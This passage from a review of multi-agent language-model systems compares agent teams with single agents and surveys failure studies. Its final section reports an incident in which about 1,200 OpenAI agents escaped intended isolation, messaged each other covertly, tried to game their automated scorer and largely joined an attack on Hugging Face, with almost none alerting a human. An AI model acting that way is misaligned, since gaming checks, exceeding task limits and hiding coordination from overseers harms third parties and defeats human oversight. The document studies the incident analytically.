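An experiment with text gave the opposite result. Salahshour cut encyclopedia abstracts in half and gave each half to a language model with a small classifier attached. With 219 topics, joint codes raised accuracy by up to 30 points over separate ones. But the team never beat the best single sender by more than 0.6 points, whatever the number of topics, even when it chose how to divide the bits.

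The team still did worse than a single sender when the budget was larger. When both senders could transmit their full guesses among the 219 topics, the receiver was right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for one sender alone. The receiver could have matched the single sender by ignoring the other sender's message, but it had to learn from examples what each of the 219 × 219 = 47,961 cells in its table meant.

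### A partnership that works out exactly

Salahshour also analyses a small problem that shows why you can't tell whether a team is worthwhile from either sender's own record. A receiver has to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and two senders can send it a total of two bits. Both senders see the same cue, which is wrong with probability ε, and each also sees a private bit that looks like a coin toss.

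With probability ρ, the two private bits match if the cue is right and differ if it is wrong. Otherwise they are independent coin tosses. Like the two connector types in Chu and Shen's example, the private bits are informative only together, and comparing them can reveal a mistake in the cue.

A single sender can do no better than report the cue, so it is right with probability 1 − ε, and its second bit is useless. In a team, one sender reverses the cue if its private bit is 1 and sends the result. The other sends its own private bit, and the receiver reverses the first message if that bit is 1. Matching private bits leave the cue as it was, and differing ones reverse it. The team is always right when the bits are linked and right half the time when they are not:

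ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

Subtracting the single sender's 1 − ε gives the most that any team can gain with two bits:

G = ½[ρ − (1 − 2ε)], or zero if that is negative

Suppose the cue is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the private bits are linked 90 per cent of the time. Then

G = ½ × [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)] = 0.05

The single sender is right 90 per cent of the time and the team 95 per cent. A controller that saw the cue and both private bits could do no better than the team, since its best rule is also to reverse the cue when the bits differ. One bit from each sender is therefore enough for the team to reach the centralized value, which no number of bits from a single sender would achieve.

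The same two senders gain nothing by working together if their private bits are linked 80 per cent of the time or less, and the team makes no errors if the bits are always linked. Each sender's accuracy and confidence are identical in all these cases, so a designer has to observe both senders on the same examples to know which case applies.

Real data confirmed that separate measurements can mislead. For the 219-topic abstracts, a rule that assumed the senders' errors were independent within each topic selected 64 teams and predicted an average gain of 1.7 points. All 64 scored lower than the single sender, by 6.2 points on average.

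Telling a real gain from luck requires observing the senders together on enough examples. In the worked case, a receiver that has seen 32 joint examples is right 94.9 per cent of the time. But a standard statistical test on 32 examples would detect the team's advantage only 6 per cent of the time, even if the receiver knew the exact probabilities. With 512 examples, the test would detect it 90 per cent of the time.

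### When dividing a budget pays

One study favours single agents and another finds teams that halve their errors, but these results don't conflict because the single agents have access to different information. In Tran and Kiela's study, the single agent has the whole question, and in Kim and colleagues' study, it can look up anything the team can. In Salahshour's study, the single agent can never see the other half of the digit, so it could get that evidence only from a partner.

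A team can lose to a single sender even when its members have different evidence. On the encyclopedia abstracts, combining the senders' full probabilities beat the single sender on the development data, so the second half of the text contained useful information. The team lost because the short messages did not carry that information or because the receiver did not learn to use it.

If one agent can get all the evidence, dividing the budget can help only if that agent handles the evidence badly, for example because there is too much to read or search. The finance tasks are the most promising case, since agents that each studied one kind of source did far better than an agent that covered them all. But it is unclear how many tokens those teams used, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it. A cleaner test would give a single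 agent more documents than it can use well and compare it with a team that uses the same number of tokens, not just one that has the same limit. None of these three studies ran that comparison.

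## Observation of deployed teams of language-model agents

Developers of working systems rarely run the comparison those studies left out, because they build teams to get results rather than to measure what teamwork adds. Their records still show how agents divide work and what they send each other on tasks that weren't designed as experiments.

### A lead agent and its workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Research, a feature of the company's Claude assistant that answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files. It works as follows:

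1. A lead agent plans how to answer the question and saves the plan, because it may lose part of its context once it passes 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several workers, typically three to five, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. The workers search in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back condensed findings.
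4. The lead agent combines the findings. It then either starts more workers or passes everything to another agent, which adds the citations.

Workers can't coordinate with each other while they search, and the lead agent can't redirect them until the whole group has finished. This resembles Goldman and Zilberstein's options, in which agents work alone between full exchanges, except that the workers send back only summaries, so the lead agent never sees most of what they read. The lead agent chooses how to divide the question but leaves the individual searches to the workers, so Research has a single planner only for dividing the work.

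In early versions, that division failed when the lead agent's instructions were too short. When the lead agent gave workers little more than the topic of the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The workers needed a clearer plan rather than more facts from each other, so Anthropic had the lead agent write more detailed task descriptions.

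A team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. If the gain is relative, it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 per cent or from 45 to 86. In one example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

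The team also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. It says teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

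These percentages come from a different test, so they can't show how much of the 90.2 per cent gain came from extra tokens. Giving a single agent as many tokens as the team might remove much of the gain, since Tran and Kiela found that single agents usually matched or beat teams with the same token limit. But a single agent may not be able to use that many tokens in practice. It has only one context window, and working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

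Anthropic advises against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, as in most programming. Communication matters most in those tasks, so the success of Research is evidence about work that agents can do with very little communication.

OpenAI also trains its frontier models to delegate, according to its August 2026 technical report on a security incident. A model can start a small number of subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool.

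### Counting failures in transcripts

Records of failed runs might show how often poor communication causes failure. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied more than 200 records from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. They used grounded theory, which means they derived their categories from the records instead of starting with a list. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they attributed 41.8 per cent of failures to the specification of the task or the system, 36.9 per cent to "inter-agent misalignment" and 21.3 per cent to poor checking of the result. Their taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger set of 1,642 records, which a language model labelled.

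The 36.9 per cent is not a measure of failed communication, because the category includes mistakes that an agent could also make alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the whole category at 32.3 per cent and breaks it down:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Not asking for needed clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
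| Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Drifting off the task, or acting against one's own reasoning (by subtraction) | 20.6% |

The last row accounts for nearly two thirds of the category. Withholding, ignoring and failing to ask together make up less than 10 per cent of failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents these figures as rates from its own runs, but they may come from Cemri and colleagues' study.

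Other applications of the same taxonomy give very different numbers. In Chen and colleagues' training experiment, which used its failure labels, coordination failures appeared in 67.8 per cent of conversations before training and 62.0 per cent afterwards, and specification failures appeared in 88 per cent both times. One conversation can have several kinds of failure, so these percentages aren't comparable with shares of all failures. But agents withheld information in nearly a fifth of those conversations, so withholding isn't rare in every system.

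The labels for causes of failure are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of failures raised no error and ended in a plausible but unusable answer. Someone then has to infer the cause, and language models that judged the same failures disagreed about it.

A count of failed runs can't show which behaviours make teams fail, because successful runs may include the same behaviours. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs and finds that problems with recovering from errors and reaching consensus dominate, but it has no successful runs for comparison. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compares failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs, but also in 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect checking differed much more, occurring in 66 per cent of failed runs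 and 14 per cent of successful ones.

In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't eliminate these failures and that teams also need good organization. Records of past runs can't show how better models will perform. In Park and colleagues' controlled comparison, the strongest model's success rate fell by the smallest proportion when the facts were split, so better models may remove at least some of the problem.

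### Agents that became a team without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

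In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

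Many of the agents faced the same obstacle, because their tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

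The agents divided this work without instructions from OpenAI. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task. It split the research into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents became recruiters and looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. The agents also developed rules for claiming ownership of shared files, calling a pause and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began to sign some of their messages cryptographically.

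#### Did they perform like a single controller?

Nobody has compared the group with a single controller. Such a controller would have to take in everything the agents saw, and many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long. The nearest practical test would be to give one agent the same tasks and total budget, but neither investigation did this.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required more than one agent, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so only the others can learn what happens next. But Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

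The agents put much of their effort into defeating a check that didn't exist. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't. They already had answers that would have passed. Sharing information spread the mistake and did little to correct it, because an agent could not see its own result.

The group fell short of an ideal controller in other ways. One agent called a pause and then found that another had overwritten its files. Another proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to reply. An ideal single controller would not have undone its own work by accident, but a real single agent with a limited context window might still have done worse than the group.

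#### Did they have a single planner?

The most active early coordinator sent only about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was running. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Several other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Most agents also seem to have joined the attack for reasons of their own. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

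| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or agreed division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

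Messages still had a large effect on what the agents did. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. News of an opportunity can prompt many agents to act in this way without anyone choosing a plan for them. All eleven of the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators.

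OpenAI's training process produced the model that nearly all the agents ran on and gave them similar habits, but the agents worked out their roles through messages. Training does not seem to have been the planner, because OpenAI did not train the models by comparing joint plans for 1,200 agents sharing this message board. It did encourage collaboration. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes improvised their own channels during training and that this behaviour had been reinforced. Common training may also have given the agents something like a shared language, because they often understood very terse messages at once.

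#### Did they share a goal?

The agents were not a team under the definition used for Dec-POMDPs, because OpenAI scored each one on its own task. They still usually shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents holding back effort to benefit from the work of others.

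The agents often had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Many thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate answer, and one that gave up a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another cancelled an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group. The agents seem to have cared about both their own scores and the group's progress, and a shared obstacle made the two aims overlap.

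Agents also took each other's behaviour as a reason to continue. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." Its participation is therefore only weak evidence that it shared the attackers' goal from the start.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part in the attack, but few of them are known to have refused. Of the 533 agents that were on the board around the time the attack began, over 90 per cent joined, so at most about 50 did not. The other 450 or so non-participants may have stopped running earlier or arrived when the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.
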